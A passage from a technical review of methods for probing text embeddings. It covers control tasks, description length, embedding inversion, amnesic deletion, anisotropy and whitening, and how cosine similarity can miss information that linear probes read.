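Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone estimating information should use the most accurate probe available, however complicated, because it gives the tightest lower bound. In their own experiment, they estimated how much BERT's token vectors reveal about parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared this with fixed fastText vectors. They assume that a BERT vector determines which word it belongs to, so it must hold at least as much information about part of speech as that word's fixed vector. Yet in six languages the estimate for BERT was lower. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They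 had trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best, but even these probes failed to extract some of the information in BERT's vectors.

They accept that simple probes can answer a different question, which is whether information is in a form that later systems can easily use. They call on researchers to define ease of extraction properly but do not do so themselves.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, question how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the classifier itself. If a probe correctly labels the token vector for "dog" as a noun, the vector may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to identify the word and memorised its label.

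To separate these possibilities, they gave every word a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. Since these tags have no basis in the language, a probe can learn them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

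They tested this on the first contextual layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018:

| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random task, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer has slightly lower accuracy, 96.6%, but higher selectivity, 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to recognise from that layer, so its probes rely less on memorised labels.

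This control does not work for word-content probes. Giving each of the 1,000 words a random label only renames the classes. If "dog" becomes class 412 instead of class 87, logistic regression learns the same weights under a different number, so selectivity is zero for every encoder. The control task is very close to a token-identity probe, which predicts a token from the vector at its own position. A probe does well on the control task when words are easy to recognise, which is what a word-content probe is supposed to detect.

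A similar difficulty arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tests a method that obtains labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation contains no information about a random task. Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation at all, because learning words largely means memorising them.

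Researchers still use control tasks. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) added random-label controls to their study of word meaning in Llama models after a reviewer asked for more checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property being probed. A control for word content has to target a different shortcut.

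*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control for a specific shortcut. Its probes predict whether transplanting one of a language model's internal states will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, so they had picked up something besides position.

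For word content, the likely shortcut is word co-occurrence. A sentence with "detective" and "corpse" is more likely than most to contain "murder", so a probe might predict "murder" from the other words even if the embedding doesn't encode it. One could test this by replacing the target word with a neutral one, embedding the sentence again and counting how often the probe still predicts the original word.

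### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. They imagine two people who both have the embeddings. Only one has the labels, and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Without any learning, sending $n$ labels from $K$ classes takes $n \log_2 K$ bits, which is nearly a million bits for the 100,000 training labels of the 1,000-word task.

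A probe can shorten the message. In the version that is easier to implement, the sender transmits a small first block of labels at full cost. Both people then train the same probe on that block, and its predictions make the next block cheaper to send. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until they reach the end. If the blocks end at positions $t_1, \dots, t_B$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

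$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{B-1} \; \sum_{m=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_m \mid \mathbf{x}_m)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_m$ is an embedding and $y_m$ its label. A label to which the probe gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and a label with a probability of 99% costs about 0.015 bits. The total is small when the probe makes good predictions after seeing few examples.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context, a large probe scored higher on random part-of-speech tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But sending the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs they tried, and description length did so for none. In a separate comparison on parts of speech, accuracy was only two points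 higher for a trained ELMo than for one with random weights (97.8% against 95.7%), but the message for the random version was about 50% longer.

Description length would suit word content better than selectivity does, because it needs no random task for comparison. Probes on two encoders might both reach 90% accuracy with 100 examples per word, but if one had nearly reached that level after ten, its description length would be shorter. The block sizes would need to be chosen carefully, however. Voita and Titov's first four blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of the data. In the 1,000-word task, that is at most 800 sentences, fewer than one per word, so no encoder could shorten the description much over those blocks. Description length also depends on the chosen family of classifiers, and it still measures how easily a probe can read word content from the encoding.

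### The autoencoder puzzle

An autoencoder has to reproduce its own input, so the embedding in the middle must carry whatever the decoder needs to write the sentence out again. One would expect excellent word-content scores. Conneau and colleagues found the opposite:

| Encoder | Untrained | Trained to reproduce the sentence | Trained to output its grammatical tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, max pooling | 88.8 | 17.5 | 10.3 |
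| BiLSTM, last state | 43.8 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Gated convolutional network | 17.1 | 16.8 | 8.7 |

Training the BiLSTM with max pooling on reproduction lowered accuracy by 71 points. Conneau and colleagues call the result curious and suggest that the embeddings store the words in a complex way that their probe cannot easily extract.

For example, an encoder could average a sentence's word vectors, multiply the average by −1 if the sentence has an even number of words, and record the sign, +1 or −1, in an extra coordinate. A decoder that checks this coordinate can undo the change, so the embedding has lost no information. But the vector for "dog" now raises a logistic regression probe's score for that word in half the sentences that contain it and lowers the score in the other half. If odd and even sentences are otherwise alike, the probe's best weights are zero, and its accuracy falls to chance.

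Training may produce a similar effect in an autoencoder. Its decoder writes the words in order, so it would help if the encoder stored each word in a form tied to its position. "Dog" as the second word and "dog" as the ninth could then produce quite different patterns, and no single set of weights would detect both.

The choice of training text does not explain the drop. Conneau and colleagues trained the autoencoder on proceedings of the European Parliament and probed it on sentences from books, but they did the same with machine translation encoders, which scored between 56.0% and 58.3% with max pooling. The explanation is still incomplete, because they do not report how accurately the autoencoder reproduced its input. If it did so badly, some words may really have been missing from its encodings. They also did not try a more powerful probe designed to recover the words.

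The encoders trained to output grammatical trees also score very low, probably for a different reason. Their target output contains brackets and labels such as "noun" but none of the sentence's words. The decoder can produce the correct tree whether a noun is "dog" or "man", so training does not push the encoder to preserve the difference. A score of 10.3% may therefore come from embeddings that have discarded much of the word content, and a score of 17.5% from embeddings that still have it, but the probe's accuracy cannot distinguish these cases.

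### Rebuilding the text from its embedding

Researchers can test whether an embedding contains the words of a text by trying to recover the whole text with a much more powerful decoder. Most of this work comes from privacy research, because companies often store embeddings in databases assuming that nobody can turn them back into text.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. They also extracted full names from the embeddings of clinical notes. Their method, Vec2Text, starts with a language model that turns the embedding into a rough guess at the text, then runs this guess through the original encoder. A second model receives the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and produces a better guess. The process repeats, and each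 round should bring the new embedding closer to the target. The repetition is important because Morris and colleagues found that a single attempt at decoding performed poorly.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial encoders. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and allowed up to five corrections. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

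| Encoder | Coordinates | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 24.5 | 47.4 |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 1,024 | 18.5 | 31.6 |
| GTR-base | 768 | 11.1 | 14.8 |

Morris and colleagues had also attacked GTR-base, an older open encoder. The gap between their results and these figures shows how much recovery depends on the texts and settings. Elaasar and Lopes point out that many of the health questions follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which may make them easier to rebuild. A language model can complete a stock phrase without finding the rest of it in the embedding. Guessing is much less likely to explain the exact recovery of 32 tokens in nine cases out of ten.

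Exact recovery of a sentence from its embedding is strong evidence that the embedding contains the words and their order, but weak evidence that they are easy to read out. Elaasar and Lopes trained two models of 220 million parameters each on about 8.8 million passages, whereas the logistic regression in a word-content probe for 300-coordinate embeddings has about 300,000 weights and trains on 100,000 sentences. The attacker can also keep calling the encoder, and with unlimited time could embed every possible sentence until one matched. This would work for any encoder that gives each sentence its own embedding, however scrambled the contents.

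Failure to recover a text may only mean that the attack was weak. Short pieces of computer code had the lowest recovery rates for all three encoders, but Vec2Text had been trained on passages of ordinary web text.

### Information that an encoder keeps but does not need

Even if a probe can easily detect a property, that property may not help the encoder perform its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training encoders on a task in which the property could not help.

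The researchers trained encoders on entailment, using the large MultiNLI dataset. For one experiment, they kept only pairs in which both sentences had a main verb in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs. Since tense no longer varied, it could not help an encoder tell entailment from contradiction. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of encoder on the same number of pairs from the full dataset, where tense varied. They then probed both sets of encoders for tense, and repeated the procedure for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

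| Encoder | Tense accuracy, tense varied in training | Tense accuracy, always past in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| BiLSTM, mean pooling | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| BiLSTM, max pooling | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 |

Guessing gives 50%. The encoders kept tense almost equally well whether or not it could have been useful, so the probe's accuracy did not show what the entailment task required. The automatic tense labels agreed with SentEval's only 89% of the time, so some other tenses will have slipped through the filter, but these seem unlikely to explain nearly identical scores across so many encoders.

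Much of the accuracy came from the pretrained GloVe vectors that Ravichander and colleagues started with, which already carry information about tense. When they started from random vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, the tense accuracy of the BiLSTM with mean pooling fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, so about two thirds of its advantage over guessing depended on pretraining. Accuracy for the number of the subject fell from 76.5% to 67.7%. With random vectors, as with pretrained ones, it made little difference whether the property had varied during training.

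Ravichander and colleagues ran a further experiment that comes very close to a word-content probe. They trained a BiLSTM on strings of the letters *a* and *b*, where one string counted as entailing another if both began with the same letter. In half of the strings they inserted the letter *c* at a random place, and its presence had no bearing on the answer. They then probed the BiLSTM's embeddings for whether the string contained a *c*, and accuracy was well above chance. Smaller embeddings kept less of this irrelevant information, while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same.

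Encoders thus retain some word content simply because they have room for it. Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers, which may retain a different amount. They also point out that this does not make probes worthless for later applications. A new classifier that takes the embedding as input has access to the information in it, regardless of how it got there. Cosine similarity, by contrast, has no learned weights to pick that information out.

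### Deleting information to see what breaks

A more direct test of use is to delete the readable information and measure whether performance suffers. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing. The simplest deletions are linear. Suppose a classifier separates sentences with "dog" from those without it along a direction $\mathbf{w}$ of length 1. One can remove that direction from every embedding:

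$$\mathbf{s}' = \mathbf{s} - (\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w}$$

Afterwards, $\mathbf{s}' \cdot \mathbf{w}$ is zero for every sentence, so the old classifier fails. A new classifier may still detect "dog" using another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the training and removal until linear classifiers do no better than guessing. RLACE, a later method, searches for the directions to remove by training a classifier and an eraser against each other.

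The experimenter then gives the altered embeddings to the system under study. Any deletion may do some harm, so a fair test compares the damage with that from deleting an equal number of random directions.

This method is hard to apply to word content. An embedding with 300 coordinates has only 300 independent directions, so erasing all 1,000 words on Conneau and colleagues' list would almost certainly leave nothing. Erasing one word is possible, but it damages others. If the vector for "puppy" has a cosine of 0.7 with the deleted "dog" direction, it shrinks to 71% of its length. A drop in performance might then come from losing "puppy" or some other property that shares the direction. The altered embeddings may also be unlike any in a later network's training data, which could lower its performance for reasons unrelated to the loss of "dog".

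Unchanged performance seems easier to interpret. Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a model does just as well after researchers suppress a property, it does not need that property. But suppressing a property completely is difficult, and the methods they tried did not achieve it.

Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, show how much a linear deletion can leave behind. They used RLACE to remove gender bias from BERT's vectors for words such as "engineer" and "lipstick":

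| Measure of gender bias | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe (%) | 99.95 | 48.7 |
| Association with career and family words | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Correlation with the bias of the 100 nearest neighbours | 0.638 | 0.601 |

After the deletion, the probe no longer detected the bias, but measures based on similarity between vectors barely changed. Words with a masculine bias still had other such words as neighbours. The initial 99.95% is less impressive than it looks, because Levy and colleagues had assigned the labels by projecting the vectors onto a single gender direction, which a linear probe can easily find, so the result after deletion matters more here. A system that still performs well after a property is deleted may be relying on information about it that remains in a form no linear probe can detect.

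Deletion can also show where an embedding holds information. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, averaged GloVe vectors and ran the 1,000-word task after replacing either the direction or the length of each embedding with random values. They measured the probe's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of answers. The probe scored 0.997 on intact embeddings, 0.994 on those with random lengths and 0.504 on those with random directions. Nearly all the readable word content is therefore in the direction. The same is true of sentence length, for which the probe scored 0.938 from direction alone and 0.548 from vector length alone. Averaged vectors get shorter as sentences get longer, but this accounts for only a small part of what probes read from real word vectors.

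### What each result permits

| Result on word content | What one may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| High score with logistic regression | The tested words are present and linearly readable | Whether anything uses them |
| High score, but an untrained encoder scores as high | The words are readable without any training of the encoder | What training changed |
| High score only with a large neural network | The words are present, but not in a form that logistic regression can read | Whether a later system could extract them |
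| Low score with logistic regression | This probe could not learn to read the words from the examples it had | Whether the words are present |
| Low score, but a decoder rebuilds the text | The words are present in a form that is hard to read | Whether anything besides that decoder can use them |
| Low score, and every decoder tried also fails | Absence becomes more likely | Whether a better decoder would succeed |
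| High score, and a task survives linear deletion of a word | The task does not need that word in linearly readable form | Whether it uses another trace of the word |
| High score, and a task suffers more than from random deletions | The task depends on something in the deleted directions | Whether that something is the word |

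## Why readable information may not affect similarity scores

A probe can read a property perfectly from an embedding even if the property has almost no effect on cosine similarity. The probe learns its own weight for each direction of the vector, so it can amplify a direction in which embeddings differ only slightly. Cosine similarity has no learned weights, so each direction counts at the scale the encoder gave it.

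### A three-coordinate example

Suppose an encoder produces embeddings with only three coordinates. The first is an offset that all sentences share, the second depends on word choice, and the third on meaning. The anchor could be "the dog bit the man" and the paraphrase "a hound sank its teeth into some guy". The distractor, "the man bit the dog", has the anchor's words but not its meaning.

| Sentence | Shared offset | Word choice | Meaning |
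|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Paraphrase | 5 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Distractor | 5 | 1 | −0.1 |

A linear probe for word choice needs only a positive weight on the second coordinate and zero weight on the others. A probe for meaning does the same with the third coordinate. Both probes classify all three sentences correctly. The meaning coordinate is small, but a larger weight compensates for its size.

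All three vectors have the same length, so their cosines with the anchor are

$$\text{paraphrase: } \frac{25 - 1 + 0.01}{26.01} \approx 0.923 \qquad \text{distractor: } \frac{25 + 1 - 0.01}{26.01} \approx 0.999$$

By cosine similarity, the distractor is almost identical to the anchor, and closer to it than the paraphrase is. Reversing the meaning lowers the cosine by less than 0.001, compared with 0.077 for reversing the word choice. Each coordinate contributes the product of its values in the two vectors, so a coordinate with values ten times smaller has an effect a hundred times smaller.

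If we now drop the offset and multiply the meaning coordinate by 20, the anchor becomes (1, 2), the paraphrase (−1, 2) and the distractor (1, −2). The anchor's cosine is then 0.6 with the paraphrase and −0.6 with the distractor. The new vectors contain no information that the old ones lacked, and linear probes do equally well on both.

The two changes have quite different effects, as one can see by making them separately:

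| Change to the vectors | Cosine, paraphrase | Cosine, distractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.923 | 0.999 |
| Drop the offset | −0.980 | 0.980 |
| Multiply meaning by 20 | 0.933 | 0.733 |
| Drop the offset, multiply meaning by 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop the offset, multiply meaning by 20 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Dropping the offset spreads the cosines out but leaves the distractor well ahead. Multiplying the meaning coordinate puts the paraphrase first, even with the offset still there. STS scores depend only on the ranking, so here the offset does no harm and the small scale of the meaning coordinate does all of it. (If the vectors differed in length, the offset could affect the ranking too.)

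Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives the row with a factor of 10, assuming that both signs are equally common. Words and meaning then count equally, so the paraphrase ties with the distractor. Choosing 20 instead of 10 requires knowing which coordinate holds the meaning.

Human ratings can supply that knowledge. One can replace the dot product in the cosine formula with $\mathbf{u}^{\top} M \mathbf{v}$, where $M$ is a learned matrix, and measure lengths in the same way:

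$$\cos_M(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top} M \mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{u}^{\top} M \mathbf{u}} \, \sqrt{\mathbf{v}^{\top} M \mathbf{v}}}$$

In the example, $M$ would have 0, 1 and 400 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In *Comparing in context*, Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd and Fennema (2022) learned such measures for pairs of words, and these consistently beat plain cosine on their main dataset. Training on sentence pairs can have a similar effect by changing the encoder itself.

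### Offsets and dominant coordinates in real encoders

Real embeddings have large shared offsets. The usual sign is a high average cosine between randomly chosen vectors. This average would be about zero if the vectors were spread evenly over all directions. Researchers call the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions anisotropy.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between the vectors that BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 give to random words in STS sentences. It was above zero in every layer that takes context into account. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. Cosines between mean-pooled sentence vectors should be even higher, because averaging fully preserves an offset that all tokens share, while the differences between tokens partly cancel.

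But the average cosine reveals little besides the offset. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that subtracting the mean from a set of vectors makes them look perfectly isotropic by this measure, no matter how unevenly they are spread. In the three-coordinate example, removing the offset would bring the average cosine to zero, but word choice would still count a hundred times as much as meaning.

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) could measure each coordinate's average contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, another transformer language model, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed about 99% of the average cosine.

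A coordinate that is large but nearly constant would raise all cosines without changing which pairs are most similar. To check for this, they removed the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained:

| Vectors | Explained after removing 1 coordinate | After removing 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last layer | 82% | 23% |
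| BERT, last layer | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, last layer | 3% | 2% |
| GloVe | 99% | 95% |

In the four transformers, a few coordinates largely determined which tokens counted as similar. These coordinates had little to do with meaning. Their values depended heavily on whether the token was a full stop or came first in the input, and setting them to zero hardly changed the words that GPT-2 and XLNet predicted.

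Standardising every coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost all layers. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also varied greatly. Timkey and van Schijndel tested single words, so we cannot infer from their results how much standardising would help on STS.

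Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) did use STS in *What do you mean, BERT?*. BERT can take two sentences at once. It adds one learned vector to every token of the first sentence and a different one to every token of the second. These vectors mark which sentence a token belongs to, not what it means, but traces of them remain in the final layer. Mickus and colleagues represented each sentence by the sum of its token vectors. When they gave BERT the two sentences of each STS pair separately, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 48.2 (multiplied by 100, as is usual for STS). When they gave it both sentences together, the correlation fell to 35.9. The markers may not explain the whole drop, because processing the sentences together also lets self-attention mix their contents.

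### Flow and whitening

If poor scaling lowers BERT's STS scores, rescaling its embeddings should raise those scores, even without new information or human ratings. Two well-known methods rescale embeddings this way.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a flow, an invertible neural network that transforms the embeddings so that they follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which looks the same in every direction. BERT itself stays frozen, and the flow learns from sentences without ratings. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, used whitening, which needs only a matrix multiplication:

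$$\hat{\mathbf{s}} = (\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{m})\, U D^{-1/2}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is a row vector and $\mathbf{m}$ is the mean embedding. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary independently (in the sense of being uncorrelated), and $D$ holds the variance along each one. Whitening therefore removes the offset and gives every direction the same variance. The table shows Spearman correlations on the STS Benchmark (STS-B) and on SICK relatedness, all from raw cosines:

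| Encoder and correction | STS-B before | STS-B after | SICK before | SICK after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, flow | 59.04 | 70.72 | 63.75 | 63.11 |
| BERT-base, whitening | 59.05 | 68.68 | 63.75 | 60.28 |
| RoBERTa-base, whitening | 57.54 | 69.43 | 60.75 | 59.56 |
| DistilBERT, whitening | 61.45 | 70.37 | 63.84 | 58.31 |
| LaBSE, whitening | 72.56 | 73.32 | 68.36 | 63.27 |

Whitening raises BERT's STS-B score by about 10 points, even though, like Wieting and Kiela's random matrix, it cannot make any new information readable to a linear probe. The information that improved the ranking was already in the embeddings, but at too small a scale to affect the cosine similarity.

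LaBSE gains less than a point from whitening. Part of its training brought the embeddings of sentences and their translations closer together, so its cosines were already useful. On SICK, whitening lowers the scores of all four encoders, which suggests that more even scaling is not always better.

Scores also depend on which sentences are used to fit the correction. Li and colleagues fitted the flow in the table to the test datasets' own sentences, without their ratings. When they fitted it to sentences from entailment datasets instead, BERT-base scored 58.56 on STS-B, slightly worse than with no correction, but 65.44 on SICK. A simpler correction, standardising the coordinates, can recover part of the gain. Using only BERT's last layer, it raised the STS-B score from 47.29 to 55.46, compared with 65.62 for a flow.

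Li and colleagues also checked how closely the cosines followed the wording. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one sentence into another, so it should correlate negatively with similarity. On the STS-B validation set, its correlation was −24.6 with human ratings and −50.5 with BERT's cosines. After the flow, its correlation with the cosines was −28.0. Wording had affected the cosines far too much, as in the three-coordinate example, and rescaling mostly corrected this without any information about which directions held meaning.

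### Is anisotropy the cause?

Li and colleagues concluded that anisotropy harms BERT's performance on STS. But flow and whitening both remove the shared offset and rescale the directions, so their success does not show which change helped. Recent results suggest that anisotropy, at least as measured by the average cosine, is a weak explanation for BERT's poor STS performance.

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, compared several ways of getting sentence embeddings from RoBERTa and from Mamba, a language model that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running state. The table gives the average cosine over 1,500 STS-B pairs, along with the STS-B correlation:

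| Embedding | Average cosine | STS-B |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, outputs at the ends of 32-token blocks | 0.9999 | 31.6 |
| Mamba, final state | 0.9992 | 28.1 |
| Mamba, mean pooling | 0.9966 | 23.6 |
| RoBERTa, CLS | 0.9985 | 53.2 |
| RoBERTa, mean pooling | 0.9839 | 65.0 |

Among Wagh and Singh's Mamba embeddings, the most anisotropic has the highest score and the least anisotropic has the lowest, which is evidence against their claim that anisotropy causes Mamba's low scores. They also describe the correlations as noise, but a correlation of 31.6 over 1,500 pairs is far too high to be chance, so cosines can rank pairs in a partly sensible order even when they fall within a tiny range. The figure for Mamba with mean pooling needs some caution, because Wagh and Singh found an average cosine of only 0.453 on ten unrelated sentences.

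An encoder can also be useful despite a high average cosine. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports that most mainstream text embedding models are still anisotropic, although they are trained to produce useful similarities. Removing anisotropy does not reliably help. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reproduced the gains from whitening BERT's embeddings. Whitening also made LLaMA2's embeddings almost perfectly isotropic, but the paper warns that greater isotropy need not improve performance. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites work suggesting that isotropy helps with STS and retrieval but may conflict with what classification and clustering need.

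The most direct test of the alternative explanation comes from Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*. They had three chat models play 30 written characters in 600 conversations per model, and took each model's internal vector just before it replied. Then they tried to identify the character, either with a linear probe or by looking at the ten training vectors with the highest cosine. The scores are AUCs (0.5 for guessing):

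| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine, whole vector | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, 10 directions taken from a probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine, 10 directions with the most variance | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

Standard corrections for anisotropy, including subtracting the mean and removing the dominant directions, did not close the gap between probe and cosine. Keeping only ten directions that a probe had found useful closed more than half of it. Keeping the ten directions with the most variance made the results slightly worse, so the improvement came from which directions were kept rather than how many. Identifying the directions relevant to the character required the labels.

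The gap between probe and cosine was much smaller when Sun and colleagues had the same models process single sentences from film reviews and tried to identify the sentiment. In this test, restricting the cosine to directions from a probe lowered the score for two of the three models. Both experiments also used internal states of chat models, which were not trained to serve as sentence embeddings.

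### Trained and untrained scoring

The same encoders may rank differently depending on whether a test trains a model on their embeddings, because a trained model can rescale each direction. For example, SentEval uses the raw cosine between two embeddings for STS, but for SICK relatedness it trains a regression that can use their element-wise products.

In the example, the products are (25, −1, 0.01) for the anchor and the paraphrase, and (25, 1, −0.01) for the anchor and the distractor. A regression that puts a weight of 100 on the third product and zero on the others recovers exactly whether two sentences agree in meaning.

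Call this encoder A, and compare it with an encoder B that has no offset and stores word choice as ±1 and meaning as ±2. B gives meaning a suitable scale but records it wrongly for one sentence in ten. It therefore gets agreement in meaning right for 82% of pairs, those where it is right about both sentences or wrong about both. If agreement in words and agreement in meaning are independent and each holds for half the pairs, the Spearman correlations with true agreement in meaning are:

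| Encoder | Raw cosine | Trained regression |
|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, but meaning has a small scale | 45 | 100 |
| B: less accurate, but meaning has a large scale | 57 | 64 |

B scores higher with the raw cosine and A scores higher with the regression, and both results are valid. B is the better choice for searching a database by cosine, while A is better when there are plenty of labelled pairs.

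Rankings of real encoders diverge in a similar way. Wang, Kuo and Li (2022), in *Just Rank*, compared STS-B scores from raw cosines with accuracy on tasks that train a classifier, among them SST2, which tests the sentiment of film reviews:

| Encoder | STS-B, raw cosine | SST2, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS | 20.29 | 86.99 |
| BERT, mean pooling | 47.29 | 85.17 |
| Average of GloVe vectors | 47.95 | 79.52 |
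| InferSent | 70.94 | 83.91 |
| BERT with flow | 71.76 | 80.67 |
| BERT with whitening | 71.79 | 80.23 |

The CLS vector has the worst score on STS-B and the best on sentiment. These tasks differ in the property they test as well as in how they are scored. Wagh and Singh offer a closer comparison because they also trained classifiers to detect paraphrases. Mamba's block-end outputs reached 73.0% accuracy and RoBERTa's CLS vector 70.9%, but on STS-B the CLS vector was ahead by more than 20 points. However, always answering "paraphrase" gets about two thirds of the paraphrase dataset right, so neither classifier had learned much.

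Even switching from one fixed similarity measure to another can change how encoders rank. Wang and colleagues ranked five BERT-based encoders on STS-B, and whitened BERT came third by cosine but last by Euclidean distance, behind ordinary BERT. They also found that flow and whitening mainly help with pairs that people rate as dissimilar. A higher STS score from these methods may therefore be of little use for tasks such as search, which depend most on distinguishing the closest matches.

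### Structure that distances do not show

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, asked whether embeddings that are close together also hold similar information. If they do, we might expect the closest vectors for a sentence to work equally well as inputs to a probe. Using BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra, they represented each sentence in three ways, by the mean of its token vectors, by its CLS vector and by the vector of one random token.

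This was not what they found. In Electra and DeBERTa, the mean and CLS vectors of a sentence were almost perpendicular, while in RoBERTa they were close together. Yet on 19 tests of word forms and grammatical agreement, Nastase and Merlo got these average scores from linear probes:

| Model | Mean | CLS | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 |
| RoBERTa | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 |
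| DeBERTa | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 |
| Electra | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 |

Electra's nearly perpendicular vectors differ by less than 0.03, and RoBERTa's close ones by more than 0.3.

They then looked for a more complex property, the sequence of phrases in a sentence and whether each is singular or plural. Their 4,004 artificial sentences followed 14 patterns, each with a noun phrase, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase. A network was trained to compress a 768-coordinate embedding into five numbers and use them to produce the embedding of a different sentence with the same pattern. Each training example included the correct sentence and seven with other patterns, but no pattern labels.

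The network did very well with BERT and Electra, even when given only the vector of one random token, but it failed with DeBERTa. After training on one type of Electra vector, it could also process the other types, including those almost perpendicular to the training vectors. Nastase and Merlo conclude that the different vectors encode this structure in the same way, through weighted combinations of coordinates that cosine similarity does not reflect.

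Shared offsets could explain this. Suppose a sentence's mean vector is (5, 0, 0.1) and its CLS vector is (0, 5, 0.1), where the third coordinate encodes some fact about the sentence's structure. Their cosine is 0.0004, so they are nearly perpendicular, but a readout that relies on the third coordinate works equally well for both.

The same possibility limits what the study implies for STS. The study's cosines compare two representations of one sentence, whereas STS compares two sentences in the same representation. If mean and CLS vectors have different offsets, they can be perpendicular to each other even if cosines between vectors of the same type rank sentences well. Nastase and Merlo also left out encoders trained for similarity because they wanted to study the raw output of pretrained models.

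## Do word-content scores predict performance on other tasks?

A word-content score could predict which encoders work well in applications even if the applications never use the information that the probe detects. Conneau and colleagues found the strongest evidence that the score does predict this. They tested more than 40 sentence encoders on their ten probing tasks and the application tasks in SentEval, then computed the Spearman correlation between each probe and each application. Word content was the only probe that correlated positively and significantly with every application. They concluded that these applications require little abstract knowledge, and that an encoder can do fairly well on them by relying on the words in a sentence.

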